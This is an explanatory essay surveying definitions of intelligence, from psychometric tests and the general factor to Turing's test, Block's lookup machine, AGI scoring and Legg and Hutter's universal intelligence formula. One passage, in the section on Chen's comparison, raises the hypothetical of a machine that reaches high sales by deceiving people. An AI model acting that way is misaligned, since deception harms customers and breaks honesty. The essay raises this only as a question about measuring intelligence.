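# Definitions of Intelligence: Capability, Adaptive Growth, Wisdom and Good Ends

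## What a definition of intelligence is for

Intelligence is a quality of mind that people attribute, in varying degrees, to one another, to animals and to machines. Psychologists test for it, schools and employers select for it, and engineers try to build it, but these groups don't agree on a definition. Some people who call a person or a machine intelligent mean that it performs well at mentally demanding tasks. Some mean that it learns quickly or copes when circumstances change. Others mean that it judges well, and a few of these would not call anyone intelligent, however able, who used that ability for bad ends.

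*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), gathers some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from people working on artificial intelligence. Legg and Hutter think that many of these definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing, and that the recurring idea is an agent that deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and adapts when the goal or the environment changes.

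That is fair to most of the list, but it overlooks at least one conflict that interpretation can't resolve. The British psychologist Cyril Burt called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and wanted testers to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry. His American colleague George Stoddard counted "social value" among the marks of an intelligent activity, along with the power to concentrate one's energy and resist emotional forces.

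The definitions fall roughly into three families, with some overlap. Capability definitions treat intelligence as the power to perform. Lewis Terman, who brought intelligence testing to American schools, defined it in 1921 as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is whatever the tests measure also belongs to this family. Adaptive growth definitions are based on learning and adjustment, an idea Herbert Woodrow stated concisely in 1921 as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Wisdom definitions are based on judgement. Alfred Binet, co-author of the first practical intelligence test, wrote in 1905 that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgement, "otherwise called good sense". He also mentioned adapting oneself to circumstances, so his definition fits the adaptive growth family as well. Binet did not require good sense to serve good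 ends, but some later wisdom definitions do, including that of the psychologist Robert Sternberg, whose "adaptive intelligence" is ability used in the service of the common good.

### Four cases

Four imaginary cases make the differences easier to see.

A program can beat every human opponent at chess but cannot play draughts or do anything else.

A child joins a class knowing very little and comes last in the first test. After that, she learns every new topic faster and with less help than any of her classmates.

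A man plans to poison his aunt for her money. He chooses a poison that leaves no trace, arranges to be abroad when she takes it, and thinks through what a suspicious doctor might ask. The doctor signs the death certificate, the police never investigate, and the man inherits her money.

An adviser left school early and scores low on intelligence tests, but her neighbours still bring her hard decisions, such as whether to sell the farm or make peace with a brother. They act on her advice and come back for more. Their trust is some evidence of good judgement, but it isn't the same thing, so a definition that counts her as intelligent needs a way to distinguish a wise adviser from a merely reassuring one.

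In *The concept of intelligence*, the philosopher of education Hand (2007) defines *competence* as the ability to do a given activity well now, and *aptitude* as the ease with which someone acquires a competence, whether or not they have it yet. By these definitions, the program has one enormous competence, while the child has aptitude but not much competence so far. Hand's example is a girl whose first attempts at calculus may show extraordinary intelligence before anyone could say she has understood it. He also points out that we can learn different things about two people from the same competence, depending on how long each took to acquire it.

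Neither term captures what is odd about the poisoner. He is competent, and for all we know he learned his chemistry quickly. To describe his case, we need to distinguish between kinds of goals.

### Means and final goals

People pursue some things only as steps towards other things. The poisoner buys poison to kill, kills to inherit, and inherits to live in comfort. He wants comfort for its own sake, which makes it a *final goal*. Everything earlier in the chain is a means. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to whatever goals one has, and the poisoner has a great deal of it. If he had picked a poison that any laboratory could detect, he would have made a mistake about means, and everybody would agree that the mistake counted against his intelligence.

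There is nothing wrong with his wanting comfort. His fault is that he doesn't value his aunt's life for its own sake, so nothing in his planning weighs against killing her. This is a large part of what people mean when they say that he has "bad ends".

The engineer James Albus, whose definition is in Legg and Hutter's collection, used the same distinction. He defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. Appropriate action raises the chance of success, which means achieving "behavioral subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal". On this account, a system can choose subgoals that do not help, but it cannot be wrong about its ultimate goal, because Albus judges everything else against that goal and gives no standard for judging the goal itself. So in a sense nearly every definition lets intelligence judge goals, since picking good subgoals involves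 judging them. The dispute is over final goals, and whether someone can be stupid, or at least less than fully intelligent, in what they want for its own sake.

### Reporting a usage and proposing one

A definition can describe the ordinary sense of a word or give it a technical one. Hand says English speakers learn the ordinary sense as children, while technical senses are deliberate variations on it for some theoretical or political purpose. He argues that psychologists' definitions of intelligence are nearly always technical. If intelligence were just what intelligence tests test, it would be nonsense to complain that the tests fail to measure it, yet the complaint makes sense and plenty of people believe it. Hand runs the same check on two other definitions. Burt defined intelligence as innate ability, which would make it nonsense to credit any of it to upbringing. Howard Gardner tied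 it to solving problems or creating products that a culture values, which would make it nonsense to say that an unintelligent person had contributed something valuable. Hand's view is that psychologists were adapting the concept to their own needs and never seriously tried to describe it.

One good counterexample from everyday speech can refute a definition that reports how people use a word. The same counterexample does not refute a stipulated definition, because it shows only that the new use differs from the old, which the stipulator already knew. But a psychologist who stipulates a definition of intelligence for the laboratory cannot then assume that the findings hold for whatever parents and employers mean by the word.

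Many definitions both describe how a word is used and propose how to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* says that the logician Alfred Tarski, in his work on truth, proposed a way of using the word "true" that he also believed to agree with everyday use. Most serious definitions of intelligence probably also do both, so checking them against the dictionary is not enough to judge them.

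### Explication and its four requirements

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap worked out the standard method for such mixtures in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. His stock example is "fish", which in its older, looser sense covered whales as well as herring. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the clearest modern account of the method, notes that the everyday concept suits a fishmonger well. Biologists needed a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis*. It means roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" and excludes whales. Astronomers did much the same in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto but kept the other eight.

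The work has two phases. Someone who wants to explicate a concept first pins down which everyday use is in question, by giving clear examples and counterexamples and by separating senses that the word runs together. Only then does he or she propose the replacement, which should meet four requirements:

- **Similarity.** In most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowed, as the whales show.
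- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept are explicit enough to connect it with other well-defined concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept figures in many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- **Simplicity.** The definition, and the laws in which it appears, are as simple as the other three requirements permit.

All four criteria are matters of degree. Simplicity ranks last and is used to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three. Because the starting concept is vague, Carnap thought we could sensibly ask only whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival, and not whether it is right or wrong.

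Carnap's work on probability has a lesson for the dispute over intelligence. Scholars of his day were attacking each other's definitions of probability, and he thought it more useful to look at what each had set out to define. He found that some were defining the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others how often something happens in the long run. Much of the quarrel had come from treating these as competing accounts of a single concept. The same may or may not be true of the families of intelligence definitions. If it is, Terman and Binet were each describing something real, but not the same thing.

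### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo applied Carnap's requirements to intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026). He wanted a definition that would allow fair comparison between humans and AI systems, and he graded six candidates. The table summarizes his verdicts.

| Intelligence as | Strengths | Main failings |
|---|---|---|
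| What IQ tests test | Long record of use in research on humans | Leaves out infants and animals; a machine may score well and do badly elsewhere |
| Solving complex problems | Simple; close to how AI researchers already measure progress | What counts as complex varies from one solver to another |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Overrates taking a small reward now over waiting for a larger one; nobody can compare a human's inner rewards with a machine's |
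| Adapting to environments | Simple; wide support among experts | Lets in bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Testable | Makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple; testable | Lets in weather-forecasting systems; does not explain why anyone acts on a prediction |

Chen then extends the sixth definition into a seventh, in which intelligence combines predicting events correctly with using those predictions to advantage. He admits that the new definition is slightly less simple but thinks it is better in every other respect.

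The exercise is useful mainly because it shows Chen's reasons, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly where. The ranking itself deserves less confidence, partly because Chen ranked his own definition first. Carnap also didn't assign weights to his requirements, so a different balance between similarity and fruitfulness could change the order. Chen changes the meaning of fruitfulness too. Carnap meant the number of laws in which a concept appears, while Chen considers whether researchers can test for the quality and whether the test results match performance in the world. Finally, several of Chen's verdicts depend on his purpose. He grants that IQ scores have been very fruitful in the study of humans, and marks them down largely because they transfer badly to machines. A psychologist not interested in machines could accept all his observations and still keep the IQ definition.

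Similarity causes the most trouble. Chen assesses it by appealing to judgements he expects his readers to share, such as that adults are not less intelligent than children. That works for bacteria but much less well for the poisoner, about whom people disagree. Chen asks whether a machine that achieves high sales by deception, with no grasp of the ethics, deserves a high rating, but he treats this only as a difficulty in measuring problem-solving. His own definition counts whatever the agent values as a benefit, so the poisoner, who foresaw nearly everything and profited from it, would count as highly intelligent.

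### What the concept is for

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that explication does not solve philosophical problems. He argued that giving a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one is a way to "change the subject". Carnap replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* reports, that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, and that they disappear once someone states them exactly. This is a good reply when the puzzle came from confusion over words, but a weaker one when people still disagree after the confusion is cleared up. For example, people who all accept that the poisoner is intelligent in Terman's sense but not in Sternberg's may still care which sense gets the plain word "intelligence", because the plain word carries praise.

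*Conceptual engineering* is the practice of asking whether a concept serves a justified purpose, and improving, replacing or dropping it if it does not. Explication is one variety, in which the purpose is scientific theory. A broader version owes much to Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000), which distinguishes three ways of taking a question of the form "What is X?". A *conceptual* inquiry spells out what we already mean by the word. A *descriptive* inquiry looks for the real kind of thing, natural or social, that our use of the word has been tracking, if there is one. An *analytical* inquiry, which Haslanger later called ameliorative, starts by asking "What is the point of having these concepts?", settles what the concept should do, and then looks for the concept that would do it best. Haslanger's own purpose was to fight injustice, and she did not present her definitions of gender and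 race as the only acceptable ones, since other purposes might call for others.

She saw that Strawson's worry applied to her too, and gave two conditions for keeping an old word while changing its meaning. The word should keep its central functions, so that it still helps to organise or explain the core of what people used it for. The change should also be politically defensible, which depends on its goals and its effects, intended or not. Anyone who redefines intelligence, whether by test scores or by wisdom, needs to explain how the new definition meets both conditions.

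People use the concept of intelligence for different purposes in different settings. In *Education without intelligence*, Gatley (2025), a philosopher of education and former schoolteacher, finds that schools in Britain and the United States use it mainly to select pupils for competitive places and to decide who needs extra support. She holds that a concept which does these jobs efficiently may still be defective if it harms pupils or society, and she proposes that educators drop it. She makes no claim about its uses outside education, such as when employers choose staff or when people justify eating cows but not chimpanzees.

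## Intelligence as performance on tests

Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test often appears in textbooks as an example of a circular definition. The reference publisher EBSCO describes it as the working definition that many psychologists have used, openly or not, while thinking it inadequate. Boring made the remark in a 1923 article for *The New Republic*, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, and it is much more modest in context.

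Boring began with facts that anyone could check by testing enough volunteers. People get very different scores on the same test, and they can't change their scores much by trying harder. Those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Children improve until they are about fourteen, on average, but keep roughly the same rank among their classmates. To discuss these facts, he needed a name for whatever the scores measured. He proposed that "at the start" intelligence should mean "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". He called this a narrow definition, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, and expected later observation to extend it.

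Boring spends much of the article warning readers not to read too much into the scores. Army psychologists had tested recruits during the First World War and reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which caused some alarm. Boring replied that only the tested capacity stops growing at that age, while knowledge and skill keep accumulating. He compared intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and compared a special ability to a machine that uses the power. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and Boring's explanation was that they had taken longer than others to learn surgery, but he gave no evidence for this.

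Boring was not always so cautious. He concluded that intelligence is largely "predetermined" by age five because children's ranks change little after that. But ranks might also stay the same because most children stay in the same sort of home and school.

### How psychologists extract the general factor

Boring thought that each test draws partly on a special ability and partly on a "common factor" that all the tests share, as the British psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed in 1904. Psychologists now call this common factor the *general factor*, or *g*. It is a statistical summary of the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

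Suppose that a thousand adults take three tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, as they nearly always are with real mental tests. Now assume that each score is a mixture of one common factor and something peculiar to that test, and that the peculiar parts have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their *loadings*, meaning their correlations with the common factor. If *v*, *a* and *p* are the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then

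*v* × *a* = 0.56, *v* × *p* = 0.48, and *a* × *p* = 0.42.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *v*² = 0.64, so *v* is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for pattern puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that is associated with the common factor: 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for pattern puzzles. The rest is special ability and measurement error. (Boring told his readers that a capacity with a 60 per cent correlation with intelligence is about 60 per cent intelligence. A modern psychologist would square the correlation and say 36 per cent.) To estimate one person's *g*, a psychologist adds up the scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings. The special abilities then partly cancel out, more so when there are more tests.

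This calculation can't show that there is only one common factor. With three tests there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so a solution nearly always exists. With four tests there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the one-factor model can fail, and with large batteries it usually does. Verbal tests, for instance, correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone would predict. This is why most psychologists now place a layer of broad abilities beneath *g*.

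Even a perfect fit would not establish what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise with no general ability at all. If each test draws on a large random sample of small, unrelated abilities, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will correlate. *g* is therefore a good summary of the correlations between scores, but Boring's "power" is a guess about their cause.

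### What the scores predict

In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children. General ability at 11 correlated 0.81 with overall results in national examinations at 16, after correction for measurement error. It accounted for about 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics results but only 18 per cent of those in art and design.

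The link with success in adult life is weaker. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, pooled studies that followed people over time and found correlations of 0.56 with education and about 0.2 with income. For many years, the standard figure for job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the evidence and argued that earlier researchers had adjusted their figures upward too much. Their estimate was 0.31, which would mean that test scores account for about a tenth of the variation in performance between workers.

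Some of this success is less impressive than it looks, because a school examination is itself a timed test with questions about words and numbers. Universities and employers also select people by examination, which accounts for some of the link between scores and careers. None of these outcomes measures wisdom or decent conduct. Still, very few other things that psychologists can measure in an hour or two predict so many later outcomes.

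This record is a large part of the case for the testers' definition. Its criteria are also public, so two examiners who follow the same manual will give a child about the same score, whereas two people who ask whether she has Binet's "good sense" may disagree. The definition also lets researchers start work without first settling what intelligence is. Boring would not say whether intelligence was inherited, because nobody yet had the correlations between parents and children. Physicists similarly used thermometers for well over a century before they had a good theory of temperature, and they found better thermometers partly by checking which ones agreed. The definition best meets two of Carnap's requirements, exactness and fruitfulness.

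### Can a test be a bad one?

Hand objected that under this definition it makes no sense to complain that intelligence tests fail to measure intelligence. This is only half right about Boring, who defined intelligence by the tests as a group. A single test can still be criticised if its scores vary widely when people retake it, or if it correlates poorly with the others. Boring applied this standard to animal research, refusing to count a rat's progress through a maze as a sign of intelligence until someone had shown the right correlations.

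Boring's definition rules out the complaint that all the tests together fail to measure intelligence. But he never presented it as the ordinary meaning of the word, which he called "much broader".

Hand has a second objection, which would apply even to tests that were perfect by Boring's standard. He thinks intelligence in the everyday sense is a kind of aptitude, and that a single test shows what someone can do today but not how hard it was to learn. He concludes that intelligence is the one thing intelligence tests cannot measure. This goes too far, because a score can be good evidence of something the test doesn't directly observe. The scores of the English eleven-year-olds predicted how much they had learned five years later. But Hand is right that a single score is a poor measure of aptitude when people have had unequal chances to learn, as with the child who joins the class knowing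 little and comes last in the first test.

The journalist Walter Lippmann had raised the question of who picked the tests in the same magazine the year before. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he warned that numerical results make an intelligence test look like a ruler. People learned long ago to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but he thought nobody had isolated intelligence in that way. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee of sports experts ordered to measure every man's athletic capacity, for the whole of his career, with tests lasting no more than an hour. The committee would have to decide how much weight to give sprinting relative to golf, and another committee might decide differently.

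Psychologists have a good answer to part of this. *Just One g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared the results of 436 adults on three large test batteries that different psychologists had put together. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or above. So within the range of things that psychologists regard as mental tests, the exact choice matters surprisingly little. But no battery tests how well people advise their neighbours on whether to sell the farm. If this skill correlates weakly with vocabulary and pattern puzzles, Boring's method will classify it as a special ability, though the neighbours might object that the method started from the wrong tests.

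### Turing's test and Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing offered the test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He treated a pass as sufficient evidence of thinking, but allowed that a thinking machine might fail. He was asking whether a machine can think or reason at all, which is a somewhat different subject from Boring's comparison of people with one another.

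In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block aimed to show that no such test could be sufficient. He first made the behavioural view as strong as he could. If "intelligent" just means "passes the test", it is absurd to ask whether a machine that passes is really intelligent, which is the same complaint Hand made about Boring. Block therefore replaced the actual pass with an underlying capacity to pass. He then removed the judge, since judges may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and giving stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. After these changes, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

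Block then described a machine that has this capacity. Only so many sentences fit into an hour of typing, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, programmers have recorded every such conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

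Block denies that he is inventing a new meaning for "intelligence". In his example, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop thinking he was a genius. So the everyday concept already takes into account how a performance was produced. Block claims only that some ways of producing good answers don't count as intelligent, not that machines must think as people do. On his view, Martians who wrote good journal articles would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

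One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences to choose from, could go 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. This works against someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, but it is much weaker against someone who uses conversation as evidence about machines that actually exist. Since a complete table could not fit in the universe, a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It might still combine a smaller table with a bag of tricks, as Block suggested, and a tester would have to check for that.

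### The functionalist answer

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher and vice president at Google, takes Turing's side in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He is a *functionalist*, meaning he thinks a thing is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. His example is an artificial kidney built from carbon nanotubes. A patient who needed a transplant would not care about the nanotubes if the device did what a kidney does. Similarly, two mathematical functions are the same if they always give the same output for the same input. He adds that scientists should be wary of claims that something looks like X on every possible test but is really Y.

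In an essay published the same year, Agüera y Arcas traces this view to Turing's 1936 work. Turing described a universal machine that could compute the same sequence as any other computing machine, given a description of that machine. So a perfect imitation of a computation is no different from the real thing, and Agüera y Arcas thinks the same is true of intelligence.

Block's machine is a problem for this view. Over one hour, the table and an intelligent person who gave the same replies would count as the same function, so Agüera y Arcas must either call the table intelligent or add a condition about what goes on inside. He can add such a condition, because he also says that functionalism need not treat people as black boxes and can study the functions that parts of a brain perform. The condition is also consistent with his rule about tests, since opening the machine to see what is inside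 is a test, and the table fails it by turning out to be a list.

The kidney example also gives a reason to look at how a system works inside. Suppose an artificial kidney worked from a stored list of responses to a patient's past blood chemistry. It might work perfectly for a year, but a doctor who discovered the list would worry that it might fail at the patient's first infection. People who ask how a machine gets its answers often have the same kind of worry about what it will do next.

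### A psychometric score for AI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues bring the testers' approach to machines. *AGI* stands for artificial general intelligence, and they define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of correlations among tests. They take ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10 per cent, and divide each into narrower tasks, such as recalling the plot of a film or rotating a shape in the mind. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100 per cent. They graded two of OpenAI's models, with these results out of ten:

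| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

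Newer models have since replaced both, so the totals are no guide to the best AI of late 2026.

The total depends heavily on the decision to add the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score based on how well the abilities hold together. Under a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 falls from 57 per cent to zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

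A deeper difficulty is that the map is based on human beings. Among people, scores on different tests rise together, so a psychologist who knows someone's mathematics score can make a fair guess about her memory. The same guess about GPT-5 would have been wildly wrong. The AGI score is also a sum and not a general factor, which exists only where scores vary together across a population. One could look for a general factor across many AI models, but it might simply reflect the amount of computing used to train them, which correlated strongly with models' abilities in research that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that debates about "general intelligence" in machines have referred so little to psychologists' existing definition of it.

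### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

Four months after Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next.

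They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the university summarises. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the level of Turing's test. The middle is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top is revolutionary discovery. The authors hold that the best models have reached the lower two tiers, and that nobody should demand the third of a machine when very few people achieve it.

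Most of the difference between this verdict and a score of 57 per cent comes from the definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to do everything on their list, while Eddy Chen and colleagues allow gaps because every human being has some. Memory is a good test of which definition is more reasonable. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, although he had lost an ability he needed to live on his own.

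Philosophers discussed the comment in replies to Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but accuses critics of bias towards humans when they object that some of these tasks involve moving a body. The bias, if it is one, was already in the definition. Tim Maudlin returned to the lookup table. He thinks that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of the behaviour, which depends on everything else we know. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a town where half the fruit on sale is wax. In the same way, he says, an unaided human's answer is good evidence of intelligence, but the same answer is much weaker evidence when it comes from a computer built to produce such answers.

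Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters. He also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This argument assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

In a reply printed in *Nature* itself, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not equally mysterious. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of text, which in his view explains the models' behaviour without any mention of intelligence. We have no such alternative explanation for people. But this argument would count against human beings as soon as neuroscientists explained the brain. A full account of how somebody solves an equation would normally be an account of her intelligence, not a reason to deny it. Prediction is also the task on which engineers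 train a model, and they can know the task without knowing what the model has learned to do to succeed at it. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the abilities arose. Block's approach seems better here, because he would ask what sort of process produces the answers rather than treat the existence of a known process as settling the matter.

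Eddy Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that language models need far more examples than a child does. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. But most people would say that the faster learner was probably more intelligent, and Hand's distinction between competence and aptitude explains why.

### When a test wears out

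Turing's test is no longer useful. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Since the machine can't have been more human than the people, the result suggests that the judges relied on signs of humanity that a machine can display more reliably than a person can. This problem was one of Block's reasons for taking the judge out of the definition.

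A benchmark, which is a standard test that AI researchers use to compare systems, can stop being useful for several reasons. The systems may have acquired the ability it measures, or they may have trained on its questions or very similar ones. Or the test may have worked for people only because those who do well on it can usually do many other things well. Playing chess well, for example, was a natural sign of broad intelligence until programs appeared that could do nothing else.

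Researchers can often find out which has happened by changing something that ought not to matter. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of his sight. Hans had been watching for small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), uses a horse that seemed to do mathematics as a warning to people who test AI, and recommends the methods that psychologists have developed for studying babies and animals. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise advise examiners to reword their questions or write similar new ones. They chose to describe tasks instead of fixing a set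 of questions, so that a system could not pass by memorising the answers. This means each examiner has to judge whether a system has really mastered a task, and two examiners may disagree, a problem that Boring's definition was supposed to avoid.

If a system still succeeds after such changes, the sceptic owes an explanation. Eddy Chen and colleagues complain about critics who always predict that machines will fail at something just beyond what they have already done. The complaint is fair against anyone who named a test in advance as proof of intelligence and dropped it once a machine had passed, but not against someone who considered the test a rough sign and has since learned that machines can pass it in a different way. Psychologists learned how informative vocabulary scores were by comparing them with what people later did at school and at work. A machine's score needs the same kind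 of check, and the human results can't replace it.

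## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The writer of an intelligence test has to choose its tasks, and Lippmann used his imaginary sports committee to show how much can depend on that choice. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing by counting every task that a computer could set.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions, mostly by psychologists such as Binet, and condensed them into one, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program. Their definition doesn't list mental abilities, and they treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has. Reasoning and planning help people reach their goals, but Legg and Hutter see no reason to rate a machine lower if it reaches the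 same goals through an ability that people lack.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. People train animals in the same way, giving a dog treats because they can't explain the trick to it.

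An agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where

- *π* is the agent, and *Υ*(*π*) is its score;
- *μ* is an environment, and Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1;
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
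- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

*K* measures complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, since a short program can print zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length almost certainly has a high *K*, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. The environment's weight is 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

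Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and an equal share for each would be zero. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and examiners mark that as correct. But the four numbers also fit the expression 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 for *k* from 1 to 4, which gives 58 when *k* is 5. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an agent that bets on simple patterns does better on average.

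*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A critic can also accept that simple explanations are preferable but question why simple tasks should count for more.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn as it goes. Legg and Hutter say that coping with a hard problem at once comes from experience, and that intelligence is closer to learning as fast as the problem allows. Under their measure, a child who joins a class knowing little and then overtakes it therefore gets some credit. Patience also earns credit. In one of their examples, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. A short-sighted agent stays at the bottom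 and ends up with less reward.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real programs are far longer.) Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist does perfectly in the simplest environment and fails in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in the simplest and very well in the others.

| | Environment A (weight 1/2) | Environment B (weight 1/4) | Environment C (weight 1/8) | Score |
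|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The generalist scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the two agents tie. The formula only adds up weighted scores and has no separate term for breadth, so a perfect record in the most heavily weighted environment makes up for failure everywhere else. This may seem odd for a definition that stresses a wide range of environments.

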